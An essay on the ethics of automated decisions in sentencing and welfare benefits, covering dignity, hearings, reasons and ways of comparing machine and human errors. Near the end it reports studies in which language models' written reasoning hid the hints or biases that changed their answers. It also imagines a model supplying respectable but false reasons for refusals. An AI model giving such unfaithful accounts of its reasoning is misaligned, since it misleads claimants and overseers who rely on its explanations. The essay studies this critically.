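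She also answers the objection that anything that acts like a moral agent is one. She says a program follows instructions, which are only stand-ins for moral reasons. A program told never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children, and its programmers could not list every exception in advance. This point is stronger against rule-based software than against language models, which can handle many exceptions that nobody listed. Her more important reply is the practical one that if we treat the algorithm as responsible, the people who designed, commissioned and audited it will escape blame and have less reason to be careful.

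Véliz argues that intelligence alone does not produce moral agency, citing psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent but lack remorse and sympathy. Combined with Susienka's argument, this implies that a judge without moral emotions could conduct a perfect hearing and pass the right sentence without giving the defendant recognition respect, and nobody in the courtroom could tell. A justice ministry can ensure that a judge is human, but not that the judge bears any of the moral weight of the decision.

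### Hurried judges and conscientious ministers

Time pressure has much the same effect. A magistrate who hears 60 cases in a five-hour day probably doesn't dwell on each person, and neither does a recruiter who rejects 300 applicants in an afternoon. Susienka says that a life-changing decision ought not to leave the decision-maker cold, and "so much the worse for us if it does". Her argument therefore counts against rushed human decisions as well as automated ones. It may also support some automation, since a court that used software for minor fines could give its judges more time for serious sentences.

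Unlike a program, the magistrate could still stop at the 41st case because something about it troubled her. Using human judges makes recognition possible but does not guarantee it. That possibility has some value, though less than actual attention would have.

Even if Véliz is right that a system cannot be responsible, the people behind it may be, and her own practical reply assumes that they are. Suppose a justice minister authorises a sentencing program knowing that it will send about 200 people a year to prison for life. She studies sample cases, visits the prisons, and accepts that she must answer for every sentence. Susienka worries about a burden spread so thinly through a community that nobody notices carrying it, but this minister notices hers. She still can't endorse each sentence individually, because she will never hear of most of the defendants.

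The disagreement is about whether officials can respect people through a carefully made general policy or must do so one person at a time. Susienka's view has some intuitive appeal, especially when the decision is a life sentence. But she says little that would persuade someone who believes the minister has already shown the defendants enough respect.

One compromise is decision support, in which the program proposes a sentence and a judge thinks it through before adopting it as his own. Susienka doubts that many judges would do that thinking. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that human supervisors can become "moral crumple zones", people whose main function is to absorb the blame for a system they only partly control.

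### How much accuracy respect is worth

Strictly, Susienka's argument shows only that if a judge and a program are equally accurate, and only the judge can give the defendant recognition respect, there is a reason to prefer the judge. But a ministry usually considers a program because it expects the program to do better, or to do equally well at lower cost.

Suppose that out of every 1,000 defendants, judges give 100 a sentence at least a year too long, and a program does so to only 60. If the ministry keeps its judges, all 1,000 defendants have the chance of recognition, but 40 more of them get sentences at least a year too long. That is not obviously the more respectful arrangement. Giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person surely includes taking care not to imprison him for a year longer than he deserves. Recognition respect is therefore a reason to want accurate sentences,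 so it can support using the program as well as keeping the judges.

Susienka allows that automation may sometimes be the best option all things considered, and asks that we be honest about the loss. She would leave it to public debate to decide which decisions to protect. That is reasonable, but a ministry cannot use her argument to decide whether 40 years is too many, or whether four would be. It seems fair to conclude that bearing moral weight can be reason enough to keep a human when the decision is very serious and the difference in accuracy is small, but that it is much less likely to outweigh a large and well-established difference.

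Some defendants may prefer an AI judge. Susienka says she does not want to stop people who have suffered biased treatment in a country that has long applied its law unequally from having an AI judge if they prefer one. If the respect is for the defendant's sake, he can presumably give it up for a better chance of the right sentence, so courts could offer a choice instead of banning automated sentences. Susienka is warier when whole populations prefer machines. She cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, and thinks it should make us ask how people came to distrust each other so much.

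### What happens to the people who hand decisions over

Her second claim is that outsourcing serious decisions also degrades the people who outsource them. She takes the term "effective responsibility" from the philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracies decay when citizens feel their contribution makes no difference. People become capable moral agents partly by making difficult judgements and living with them. If a system makes the judgements, she argues, people lose that practice and the sense that their society's decisions are theirs.

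This is a prediction about people's characters, and Susienka offers little direct evidence for it. She thinks the damage is slight in any single case and builds up as the practice spreads. The damage would also depend on what officials did with the time they saved. A doctor who no longer decides routine referrals might lose her judgement, or might use it on more difficult cases.

If human judges are less accurate than the program, keeping them so that they can exercise their moral capacities means some defendants will serve longer sentences. That also comes close to treating those defendants merely as means.

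But Susienka also describes a benefit to everyone. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to one person after another may come to doubt the law, and she cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding's view that in a free society, saying what the law requires always raises the question of whether to obey it. Her examples of people who chose not to obey include those who defied the US Fugitive Slave Act and juries that acquit against the law. If a program applied such a law perfectly, the question would never come up. This fits Thomsen's worry that automation would remove the discretion judges use to soften populist sentencing laws. Susienka's argument is probably the best part of her second claim, although it is really about bad laws, and making it means granting that the "correct" sentence may be unjust.

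### A judge who could stand in the dock

A related argument rests on the judge's position, regardless of how much attention the judge pays. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect machines to outperform human experts increasingly often, so they want a defence of human judgement that does not depend on people catching the machines' errors. They argue from democratic equality that people who make decisions should be people who could themselves be affected by decisions of the same kind, so that the judge and the judged could in some meaningful sense change places. A juror who convicts a man of fraud knows that one day another jury could try her. This encourages the thought "there but for the grace of God go I" and makes the verdict an act of self-government by people who live under the same law.

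Their main example is the criminal jury, though they don't claim that juries arose for this reason. They say the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it also has robot defendants.

Role-reversibility, unlike bearing moral weight, does not depend on how long the decision-maker thinks about a case. The magistrate with 60 cases meets the requirement even if she is not paying attention, because she could herself face a charge. Since she can meet it without paying attention to the defendant's case, meeting it does rather little for the defendant by itself.

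It is also doubtful how far real judges could change places with defendants. Any judge can legally stand trial for shoplifting, but a well-paid judge is very unlikely to steal food because she is hungry. If being subject to the same law is enough, a minister who authorises a sentencing program also meets the requirement, because the program would sentence the minister for breaking into a shop. If the judge must face a realistic prospect of being in the defendant's situation, many human judges fail. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson need a standard between these two that admits judges and excludes ministers. They could apply the requirement only to whoever decides the particular case, but then, like Susienka, they would have to explain why a general decision isn't enough.

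Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves more substantive ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. One such end might be to stop a ruling class from punishing others in ways it would never suffer. Human judges who were exempt from the law would be dangerous for that reason. A program does not belong to a class it might favour, so its immunity from prison matters less, provided that the people who control it are not immune too. On this view, a democracy needs role-reversibility while its judges are human but may not need it once AI judges replace them.

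That reply fails if changing places matters for its own sake. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, call it a deontic reason, one that holds even if machines produce better results in every way. But they also value it because it makes mercy easier, and they hold that a humane legal system needs mercy and that nobody can automate mercy, even in principle.

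A program can give some offenders a lighter sentence than they deserve. But if it does so by following a rule, an offender who meets the rule's conditions has a claim to the lighter sentence, and mercy is usually something a person has no claim to. A language model could recommend leniency without such a rule. Whether the resulting shorter sentence would be mercy depends on whether mercy has to come from someone who feels compassion, and on Véliz's account no current system does.

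Mercy that comes from imagining oneself in the dock can also allow prejudice to influence decisions, as the ballet judges' capacity to be moved did. A judge can more easily picture herself as a defendant who talks like her and went to a similar school, so she may show him mercy but not show it to a man whose life she can't imagine.

### Who condemns the offender

A court that punishes an offender also tells him that he did wrong, which an insurer refusing a claim does not. The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that this condemnation separates punishment from a mere penalty such as a parking fine. Taylor (2023) argues in *Justice by Algorithm* that the court expresses it partly through the sentence. A court that imposes six years, when others have received three for the same offence, shows the public and the victim how serious this crime was, and shows the victim that the community takes her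 rights seriously.

Taylor compares two imaginary judges. Judge Judy weighs each case herself. Judge Joe always imposes the sentence that a program recommends, and the program is exactly as good at sentencing as Judy. Taylor thinks that when Joe imposes a sentence, he does not himself condemn the offender, because he is not the sentence's author. Joe may still be accountable, in that we could blame him for relying on a bad program. But if he gives one burglar two years and another four, the difference does not express any opinion of his about which burglary was worse.

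One reply to Taylor is that the guilty verdict and the prison term already condemn the offender, so it is unclear what the judge's own reasoning adds. The victim can learn how seriously the court takes the crime from the length of the sentence, however the court arrived at it. Taylor gives no evidence that victims gain anything more from a judge like Judy. Condemnation also probably does not have to come from the judge's own opinion. When an English judge gives a murderer the mandatory life sentence and tells him that he did something terrible, everyone in court hears a condemnation, although the judge did not choose the penalty. Joe could say the same words and mean them, since he knows what the offender did.

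Taylor can accept the point about mandatory sentences, because he doesn't think the judge has to do the condemning. He requires "meaningful public control", under which people with the standing to act for the political community must be responsible for each sentence. They could be the officials of a public agency who write the sentencing program and express the community's view when they decide to punish one kind of crime more heavily than another.

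The argument is therefore about who builds the program and how. A rule-based program of the kind Thomsen wants, written and published by a public body, could meet Taylor's condition. COMPAS looks much worse, because a private company developed it and keeps its workings secret. Taylor doesn't rule out private contractors, but they would have to work under effective democratic control. He also sees a difficulty with machine learning, since no programmer chose the calculation that produces the sentence. A court that let a commercial language model decide sentences would have both problems.

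Taylor lets designers do what Susienka says must happen case by case. The difference makes sense if condemnation is mainly a message to the public about how bad certain crimes are, since officials can settle that in general terms, whereas recognition is for the defendant.

### Whether "dignity" adds anything

Susienka states her conclusion in terms of human dignity, a term some philosophers distrust. Critics in bioethics called it a "conversation stopper". *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* argues that people use it as a slogan, or as a substitute for more definite values such as equality and autonomy. The European Union's AI Act mentions dignity six times without defining it, and writers have appealed to it both for and against robots that care for the elderly.

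No sentencing program can take away a defendant's intrinsic dignity, but Susienka thinks people treat him as though he lacked it when they leave his sentence to a system. In *Is Automated Therapy Dignified?*, Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren (2026) don't try to define dignity, but they follow the philosopher Suzy Killmister in separating three ways someone can suffer a loss of it. He may have to break his own standards, the community may see him break its standards, or, as in Susienka's complaint, others may deny him the recognition respect that goes with his status.

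Different aspects of respect for a person can conflict, as they do in therapy by software. Some patients find it degrading to tell another person about their mental illness, and a machine can spare them this if it keeps their data safe. The same could be true of a benefit claimant who has to explain that he can no longer wash himself. A human official might give him more recognition but also embarrass him more.

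Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* (2026), argue that AI threatens the social dignity of the judge's office, which depends on public recognition and on how judges behave. They think the debate has focused on the wrong kind of dignity, since AI leaves the intrinsic dignity of human beings untouched. In their example, a stranger spits near the feet of Cynthia, an appellate judge, without knowing who she is. He insults her but doesn't lower her standing as a judge. AI could lower that standing, because the public respects judges partly for deciding what counts as good evidence and argument and for giving reasons for their rulings, and if software does the interpreting, judges may merely oversee its output.

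A loss of standing for judges does not by itself wrong the people they sentence. Tamez and Symons themselves say it might sometimes be good for a social role to lose dignity. If a program gave fairer sentences and judges lost standing as a result, most defendants would probably not mind. The stronger worry is that the public might stop accepting court decisions, but that would depend on whether people came to trust the program.

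They also agree that people can fail to honour someone's intrinsic dignity, and they accept that leaving old people to the care of robots arguably does so. This is very close to what Susienka means when she says that an automated decision degrades a defendant, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Her argument also doesn't need the word "dignity", because each step is about recognition respect and who bears the weight of a decision. Someone who finds dignity a useless concept can still ask whether those steps are true.

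## Individual judgement, a hearing and reasons

Someone who complains that a computer treated him as a data point may want the decision-maker to judge him on his own case and not by the record of similar people. He may also want a hearing, meaning a chance to speak before the decision, or reasons that he can check and dispute. These demands are practical, and he may make them without caring whether anybody bore the moral weight of the decision.

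Suppose a man with epilepsy lives alone and claims a weekly benefit for people who can't live safely without help. He fills in an online form about how far he can walk, how often he has seizures, and whether he can wash and cook without help. A predictive model compares his answers with earlier claims. Of every 100 people who answered as he did, 12 needed daily help, so the model gives him a score of 12%. The agency refuses everyone who scores below 50%, and he gets his refusal the same evening.

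The form had no question about his dog. For six years the dog barked a minute or so before each seizure, which gave him time to turn off the cooker and lie down. The dog died last month. He truthfully wrote that he cooks without another person's help, but he is no longer safe doing it.

The agency could meet some of these demands and not others. It could phone him before deciding and still refuse him because of how other claimants turned out. It could also send him a complete account of the statistics without letting him speak.

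### A fact the form leaves out

Thomsen considers the objection that no program can take account of the unique features of each case. Every case has an infinite number of features, so designers can't list them all in advance. He replies that nearly all of them are irrelevant. The temperature in Marrakesh at the time of a burglary, for example, has no bearing on the sentence. A theory of just sentencing determines which features matter, and a judge needs that theory as much as a programmer does. Designers can include the features that are relevant under the theory and leave out the rest without doing any harm.

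The purpose of a benefit can also show which facts matter. This benefit exists for people who are unsafe at home, so the dog's death matters, and nobody needs a new theory to see why. But the designers did not include it, because it never occurred to them. Thomsen's reply shows that there is a right answer about whether the dog matters, though it doesn't show that designers will think of every relevant fact.

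Thomsen would have a judge identify any mitigating circumstances, and the agency could likewise add a field for anything else that makes a claimant unsafe. This would work, but only because a person would read the claim and realise that a dead dog belongs in that field. People who object to automation because every case is unique would then get much of what they want.

Having a person fill in the fields isn't enough if the fields are too narrow. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes an American system for deciding who gets a carer from the state. An assessor visited one claimant and recorded no foot problems, because the claimant was an amputee. The answer was accurate, but it gave the program misleading information.

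Language models make narrow form fields less of a problem, because they can read a letter about a dog as easily as a ticked box. They might still give the dog too much or too little weight, but that would be a problem with their accuracy.

### Officials generalise too

Even a model that had information about the dog would interpret it using what the model had learned from other cases. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, describes a "powerful intuition" that proving something about a crowd of people who resemble you differs importantly from proving it about you. He doesn't share the unease about automated judges that often comes with this intuition. But he thinks the intuition is probably the best basis for a general objection to them, because it would still apply if the software were fair and everyone could understand it.

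He tests it with two bail hearings. In one, the judge orders a man's detention on the advice of a program that weighs his age, sex and alleged offence. In the other, the judge looks at similar facts, along with the man's demeanour, criminal record, lack of steady work and drug problem, and orders his detention herself. She also relies on generalisations about what people with drug problems or no job tend to do. The main difference is that researchers have tested the program's generalisations, while hers come from her own experience. Even the reliability of an eyewitness's evidence depends on how well people in general recognise and remember faces.

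An experienced benefits official would also generalise. She might refuse a claim because people who can cook for themselves usually manage alone. Barocas and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, give the example of a skilled driver whose insurance costs more because he owns a red sports car. He wants the insurer to judge his own driving, so he installs a tracking device. The insurer then has better information about him, but it can interpret that information only by comparing it with other drivers' data, so it still judges him by generalising from other people.

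Any prediction about a person requires generalising, so it is wrong to complain that only machines generalise. One can still make the more modest complaint that the decision-maker ignored information that would have distinguished this person from the others, but that can apply to officials as well as to software.

Chiao discusses a standard example in which 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and no evidence shows which one held back. A court that convicted all of them would be right 99 times, yet many people think it should not convict any of them on this evidence. Chiao suggests that convicting them all seems troubling because the court would be making no effort to find the innocent man. The benefits agency makes the same mistake when it refuses all 100 people who gave the same answers. It is right about 88 of them but doesn't identify any of the 12 who need help, though a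 nurse who phoned all 100 would probably find several.

How much the agency should find out about a person depends partly on what it is deciding. In *Sentencing algorithms and equal consideration of interests*, Bracanović (2025) imagines a prisoner, Mr Blue, who is refused parole on an algorithm's recommendation. Critics might compare him to an applicant for military pilot whose weight the military predicts from his height and other traits instead of weighing him. Bracanović replies that the military also needs to know how likely the applicant is to fall ill over the next ten years, which it can only estimate by comparing him with other people. He concludes that individual scrutiny is essential for deciding whether someone committed a crime but less important for predicting whether he will commit another.

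This distinction counts against the agency. A nurse could visit and find out whether the man can cook safely today, so that question is more like his weight than like a forecast of whether he will still need help in five years. Gathering information costs money and can be intrusive, so no agency has to collect everything. But as Barocas and colleagues point out, people are often willing to volunteer relevant facts at little cost, and the man would gladly have told the agency about the dog.

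Other philosophers explain the right to be treated as an individual in terms of people's choices. Sabera (2025), in *Beyond “Fairness”*, adopts Benjamin Eidelson's account, on which we must treat a person's past decisions as his own and recognise that he can reflect on his inclinations and control them. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, thinks the right is about sharing the benefits and burdens of law fairly. On her view, the state may use statistical predictions if citizens can tell in advance which facts will count against them and can choose to avoid those facts. Sabera objects that this view leaves out autonomy. Another problem is that facts people seem to control, such as whether their friends have been arrested, often depend on where a person grew up.

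Both accounts are about criminal law, and they fit a disability benefit poorly. Nobody can choose to avoid epilepsy, and the benefit ought to depend on things claimants did not choose. The accounts would fit better if the agency's software flagged the man as a likely fraudster because several of his neighbours had cheated. He would then be under suspicion because of other people's choices and could do nothing to avoid it.

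Insisting on individual evidence can also harm the people it is meant to protect. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), which Chiao discusses, a man on death row in Georgia offered a statistical analysis suggesting that people who killed white victims were far more likely to be sentenced to death than people who killed black victims. The US Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four, holding that even if the analysis was sound, he had not shown that any official had discriminated against him personally. If the benefits agency consistently underrated epilepsy, the man claiming benefits would have the same difficulty, because that pattern would show up only in statistics.

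### A hearing before the decision

The simplest way for the agency to learn about the dog would be to ask the man whether there is anything else it should know. A hearing can make the decision more accurate, and Chiao counts giving people a say as a separate value. The hearing should come before the decision because the man may otherwise go without the money for months while he appeals. An official who has already refused him may also be reluctant to admit a mistake.

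Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020), in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, discuss *Gardner v. Florida*, in which a trial court imposed a death sentence based partly on a report that it had not fully disclosed. The US Supreme Court objected that the defendant had no opportunity to "deny or explain" the information in the report. By this standard, a hearing requires that a person know the evidence against him and be able to answer it.

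Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to crimes related to a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin, made a similar argument about COMPAS, the commercial risk-scoring tool. The judge had referred to his COMPAS scores when sentencing him, although the developer warned against using the tool for that purpose. Loomis complained that he couldn't challenge a score whose calculation was secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, because most of the information behind the score was either his criminal history or his answers to a questionnaire, and he could check both. He also claimed a right to an individualised sentence. The court accepted that a sentence based on the score alone would violate such a right, but upheld this one because the judge had considered other facts about him.

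Letting the man with epilepsy check the information would not help him, because every answer on his form was correct. He needs to add a fact, which he can do only if the agency accepts evidence that the system's designers did not plan for.

The agency must also be willing to change its mind. Houston's school district used a private company's software to score its teachers and forced some of them out because of their scores. Rubel and colleagues report that when the district found a mistake in a teacher's score, it refused to correct it. A new analysis would have cost money and might have changed every other teacher's score. Talking to the district would not have helped a teacher in that position. A federal court found that the district had infringed the teachers' procedural rights, since they had no meaningful way to make sure that their scores were right.

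Language models could make hearings much cheaper. Chiao described these systems in 2023 as highly trained pattern-matchers, but a current model can hold a sensible conversation about a claim. It could call every claimant, ask whether anything has changed at home, and follow up on details the claimant mentions.

The conversation is a hearing only if it can affect the decision. If a chatbot records the story about the dog and the agency then decides by the old score of 12%, the man has not had a hearing. The agency can check this by running the claim with and without the dog and comparing the results. Even if the dog makes a difference, Susienka would presumably say the man has not received recognition respect, because nobody has listened to him. But if he mainly wants the benefit, he may prefer a program that takes account of what he says to an official who listens but refuses him regardless.

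### Reasons the claimant can use

*Sentencing and Algorithmic Transparency*, a chapter on the use of AI in courts, finds that critics often complain about opaque algorithms but rarely explain what is wrong with them. Rubel and colleagues offer an explanation based on autonomy, which they take to include being able to run one's life according to one's own values. They argue that this requires information for two purposes.

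People need some of it to act, which Rubel and colleagues call practical agency. The man has to decide whether to appeal and what to say if he does. A letter that says only "your score was 12%" doesn't help him. If the letter said that the agency refused him because he can cook without help, he would know to tell the agency about the dog.

People also need to understand important events in their lives, even if they can't change them. Rubel and colleagues call this cognitive agency. A Houston teacher who lost her job might keep some of her self-respect if she knew the scoring system was flawed, even if she couldn't get the job back. An explanation could also reassure the man if he started to wonder whether he was exaggerating his illness. Loomis may well have received the same sentence without COMPAS, but Rubel and colleagues still think he was wronged, because he was entitled to understand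 how the court had assessed him.

Reasons also let people challenge the method itself, though knowing them doesn't guarantee a remedy. Rubel and colleagues think a system wrongs people if they could not reasonably endorse it. Whether they could depends on how reliable the system is, whether it holds them responsible for things outside their control, and how much is at stake. Teresa Wagner, a physical education teacher in Tennessee, was assessed partly on her whole school's test results in subjects she did not teach. In a single year the school's score fell from the best possible to the worst, and she lost her bonus, although observers still rated her teaching as excellent. She understood what was wrong with the system but lost in court, because the state only had to show a conceivable rational link between its policy and a legitimate aim.

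### Whether human decision-makers do any better

Chiao, like Thomsen, points out that human decision-making is often opaque too, and adds that critics who demand transparency only from software may be applying a double standard. An official might refuse the man because she is tired or finds him irritating, then write that he can cook for himself, and she may even believe it. According to Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues suggest that people demand more explanation from algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

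Barocas and colleagues answer that software should be compared with the whole system in which an official works, not with the official alone. A benefits agency normally constrains its officials with rules, records, written reasons and appeals. Barocas and colleagues quote the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who says that institutions require reasons precisely because human decision-makers are "inscrutable and prone to bias and error". If the agency replaces this whole system with a model, the model should come with the same protections.

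This seems right, and it turns Chiao's point into an argument for demanding reasons from both. It also explains why the official's reasons can be useful even if she is wrong about her own motives. An appeal tribunal can ask whether the reason she wrote down is true and whether it justifies refusing the claim, without needing to know what she was thinking.

A predictive model makes this harder, because a fact can predict need without being a good reason to refuse help. Barocas and colleagues imagine a coach who picks runners by shoe colour. If people with big feet run faster, and the only shop sells large shoes in blue and small ones in red, the coach will reliably get a fast team, but this way of choosing still seems foolish. Suppose the model had marked the man down for filling in his form after midnight, because few people who did so turned out to need help. The pattern might be real, but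 most claimants would not accept it as a reason to refuse them.

Rubel and colleagues concede that committees and bureaucracies can be opaque too, but they think algorithms often make the problem worse. People tend to trust mathematical models too much and hesitate to criticise what they don't understand, and companies can keep their software secret. Organisations can also use an algorithm to hide their own part in a decision, which Rubel and colleagues call agency laundering. If the agency writes that "the assessment found you ineligible", the man may not realise that managers chose the 50% cut-off and that he could object to that too.

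### When a language model gives the reasons

A language model can write the man a clear and polite letter saying that the agency refused his claim because he can cook and wash without help. The model may have produced the refusal for some other reason, even though the letter looks like the kind of explanation he needs.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint about the answer. Both models wrote out their reasoning before answering. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, about 39%. In the other cases, someone reading the reasoning would not have known that the hint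 had changed the answer.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) changed individual facts in a question to see which ones affected a model's answer, then compared the results with the model's explanation. Some explanations hid the influence of social bias, and others were misleading about which medical evidence had affected the answer.

These studies show that an explanation can be fluent and plausible and still leave out what changed the model's answer. We can't use their figures to estimate how often a benefits model would misreport its reasons today, because newer models have replaced the ones tested and neither study was about benefit claims.

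This matters less for the man's own appeal than it might seem. If the letter says that he can cook safely, he can explain about the dog, and a tribunal can decide who is right without knowing what happened inside the model. But if the model actually marks people down for poor spelling, each refused claimant gets a letter with a respectable reason, and none of them can see the pattern. The agency can look for it by resubmitting many old claims with only the spelling changed. This is easier with software than with an official, who might remember the claim or notice the test. In this respect a model can be more transparent than a person, but only if somebody runs the tests and publishes the results.

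A language model could also respond to every successful objection with a new reason for the same refusal. If the man proves that he can't cook safely, the agency could send a second letter refusing him because he can walk to a café. Officials sometimes do this too, but a model can do it instantly and for as long as the claimant keeps writing. To give him reasons he can effectively contest, the agency would have to commit to the reasons in its first letter and pay him if they were wrong, unless it found new evidence.

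## Comparing a system's decisions with a human's

A program that gives 60 defendants in 1,000 an excessive sentence is obviously better than judges who give one to 100, but calculating those figures requires knowing the right sentence in every case. In *Artificial Intelligence at Sentencing* (2025), the philosopher Jesper Ryberg argues that any plausible standard for comparing programs with people in court depends on an ethical theory of how severely to punish, and that no existing theory is developed enough. If he is right, American courts have used risk tools such as COMPAS for more than two decades without being able to tell whether the tools improve on the professionals who used to make the predictions.

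### Why accuracy is not enough

Comparing predictions means looking at which kinds of mistakes are made, as well as how many. Ryberg gives the example of a Covid test. A false positive keeps someone at home for a few days unnecessarily, but someone with a false negative may go out and infect other people. We might therefore prefer a test that makes more mistakes overall if it gives fewer false negatives. Likewise, a less accurate risk assessment can be the better choice if its mistakes are less harmful.

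A simple formula takes both kinds of mistake into account:

total cost = (false positives × their cost) + (false negatives × their cost)

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 offenders would reoffend. A human assessor makes 200 false positives and 50 false negatives, so she judges 75% of the offenders correctly. A system makes 100 of each and judges 80% correctly. The table shows the total harm from each one's errors if a false positive counts as 1 unit.

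| Cost of one false negative | Human's total cost | System's total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 200 |
| 2 | 300 | 300 |
| 4 | 400 | 500 |

The system is better only if a false negative is less than twice as bad as a false positive. Someone who thinks releasing a future offender is four times as bad as detaining a harmless person should keep the human decision-maker, even though the human makes 50 more mistakes than the system.

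The harm done by a wrong prediction depends on what the court does with it. If "high risk" means a weekly meeting with a counsellor, a false positive does little harm, but if it means two more years in prison, it does great harm. A false negative might lead to a stolen bicycle or to a stabbing, and nobody knows which in advance. Many theories of punishment also limit how severely the state may punish a given crime. If a false positive pushes a sentence over that limit, this is arguably a greater wrong than adding the same number of months within it. Treating all false positives as equally harmful is therefore a simplification, even if it is often the best we can do.

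One could ask the public how bad each kind of error is. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* reports a study in which researchers in Germany asked people to imagine 100 offenders at risk of reoffending, and to say how many of them a program could wrongly clear at most. They also asked about false alarms. People thought the algorithms made fewer errors than they do, and would accept fewer still. This doesn't help much with choosing between the assessor and the system above, because people who want fewer errors of both kinds have not said how many of one kind they would accept to avoid one of the other.

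### Comparing at more than one cut-off

The comparison above may also be unfair to the system, because its owners can change the cut-off. Suppose they lower it, so that the system flags more people and makes 180 false positives and 40 false negatives. It then makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than the assessor, which statisticians call dominating her, so it is better however serious each kind of mistake is.

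The comparison usually uses two rates. The true positive rate is the share of actual reoffenders whom the assessor flags, here 150 out of 200, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless people whom she flags, here 200 out of 800, or 25%. At its original cut-off, the system's rates were 50% and 12.5%, so it did worse than her on the first and better on the second. Plotting the system's two rates at every possible cut-off gives an ROC curve. If the assessor's rates fall below that curve, the system has a cut-off at which it does at least as well as she does on both rates and better on at least one.

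If a system dominates a human decision-maker, making no more false positives or false negatives than she does and fewer of at least one, that can settle whether to replace her without agreement on how bad each error is. But the choice of cut-off does depend on how bad each error is. The system should flag a person when the expected harm of leaving him alone is greater than the expected harm of flagging him. If a false negative is twice as bad as a false positive, the system should flag him when his risk is above one in three. If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is one in two.

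### Using judges as the standard

Unlike a prediction, a criminal sentence can't be checked by waiting two years to see whether it was correct. Ryberg (2024), in *Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, considers how to compare two sentencing programs, and most of what he says applies equally to comparing a program with a judge. He begins with the idea that the better program is the one whose sentences are closer to those human judges would have given.

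Scoring programs by their agreement with judges assumes that the judges were right, so no program can ever outperform a judge on this measure. Suppose a biased judge gives a man eight months when an unbiased one would have given him six. A program that recommends six months gets a worse score than one that copies the bias. Ryberg cites many studies that found harsher treatment of black and brown people, in the United States and elsewhere. He adds that developers of programs for reading medical scans hope to catch what radiologists miss, not merely to match them.

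A better standard would be how well the sentences fit our best ethical theory of punishment. Ryberg thinks this is almost a truism, but that nobody can currently apply the standard because philosophers disagree about which theory is best. Consequentialists justify punishment by its effects, such as preventing crime, while retributivists hold that offenders should get what they deserve, and each view has many versions.

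Even someone certain of one theory of punishment would struggle to work out the length of a sentence from it. A consequentialist would have to know whether a burglar's seventh month in prison prevents more harm than it causes, and the evidence is rarely that precise. Retributivists have mostly defended ordinal proportionality, the principle that worse crimes should get harsher sentences and equally bad crimes equal ones. A country can satisfy this principle whether its longest sentence is five years or fifty.

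Theorists do agree that many offenders currently get sentences that are much too harsh. Andreas von Hirsch, a leading retributivist, has argued that even the worst crimes should seldom bring more than five years in prison. So perhaps we should prefer the more lenient program, as long as the programs we compare stay fairly close to current sentences. Without that limit, the rule would favour a program that let every murderer go free.

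Ryberg objects that one program may be more lenient than another to some offenders and harsher to others. In his example, one program gives three offenders 3, 6 and 8 months, another gives them 4, 3 and 9, and all six sentences are too long. The second program imposes less time in total, 16 months rather than 17, but the first is more lenient to two of the three offenders. As far as Ryberg knows, no modern retributivist has explained how to compare such patterns.

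He concludes that we can reject absurd programs but can't rank realistic ones, since any program a government would seriously consider will stay close to existing practice. If a program's sentence and a judge's differ by only two weeks, choosing the wrong one does little harm to any one offender, but over 10,000 offenders the difference adds up to nearly 400 years of imprisonment.

### Douglas's panel of experts

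The philosopher Thomas Douglas replied that we can compare programs without knowing which theory of punishment is true. He would ask experts with different views of punishment for the best sentence in each of a range of cases, and use the mean or median of their answers as the target. He would then judge the program that comes closer to these targets overall to be the better one. Douglas claims that this method is very likely to identify the better program, not that the targets are the just sentences. The method can also assess a program that is lenient to some offenders and harsh to others, because it adds up the results over many cases.

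Ryberg (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Assessment of Sentencing Algorithms*, likes the idea of averaging the sentences experts would give but has three objections. First, some experts would send a burglar to prison and others would choose a different kind of punishment, such as repairing the victim's door, and these can't be averaged. Second, even when all the experts choose prison, the average may have no justification. If a consequentialist thinks one year is right and a retributivist thinks three, both will regard a two-year sentence as wrong. Third, if theories of punishment don't yield precise sentences, the experts can't derive any from them, so there may be nothing to average.

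Whether the objection about averages succeeds depends on how the harm of a wrong sentence grows with the size of the error. Suppose the two experts, who recommend one year and three years, are equally likely to be right. A one-year sentence is then either right or off by two years, while a two-year sentence is always off by one. Both are off by one year on average, so if an error of two years is twice as bad as an error of one, the compromise gains nothing and Ryberg is right. If it is more than twice as bad, which many people would accept for prison, the compromise does less harm on average.

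Ryberg calls the lack of precise theories perhaps his most important objection. Experts could still name a number, as judges do every day, but it would come from their intuition, not their theory. Douglas's method might show that a program agrees with thoughtful people, which is worth knowing, but a critic could fairly ask why a philosopher's hunch about seven months is better than an experienced judge's.

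Another kind of evidence can be used without knowing the correct decision. Suppose two judges sentence identical burglars, one to four months and the other to eight, and a program gives both of them six. If four months is just, the judges' errors total four months, and so do the program's. If six months is just, the judges' errors still total four months, but the program makes none. Whatever the just sentence is, the program's total error is never larger than the judges' and is sometimes smaller. So a program that gives the judges' average sentence but removes the variation between them is at least as good by this measure.

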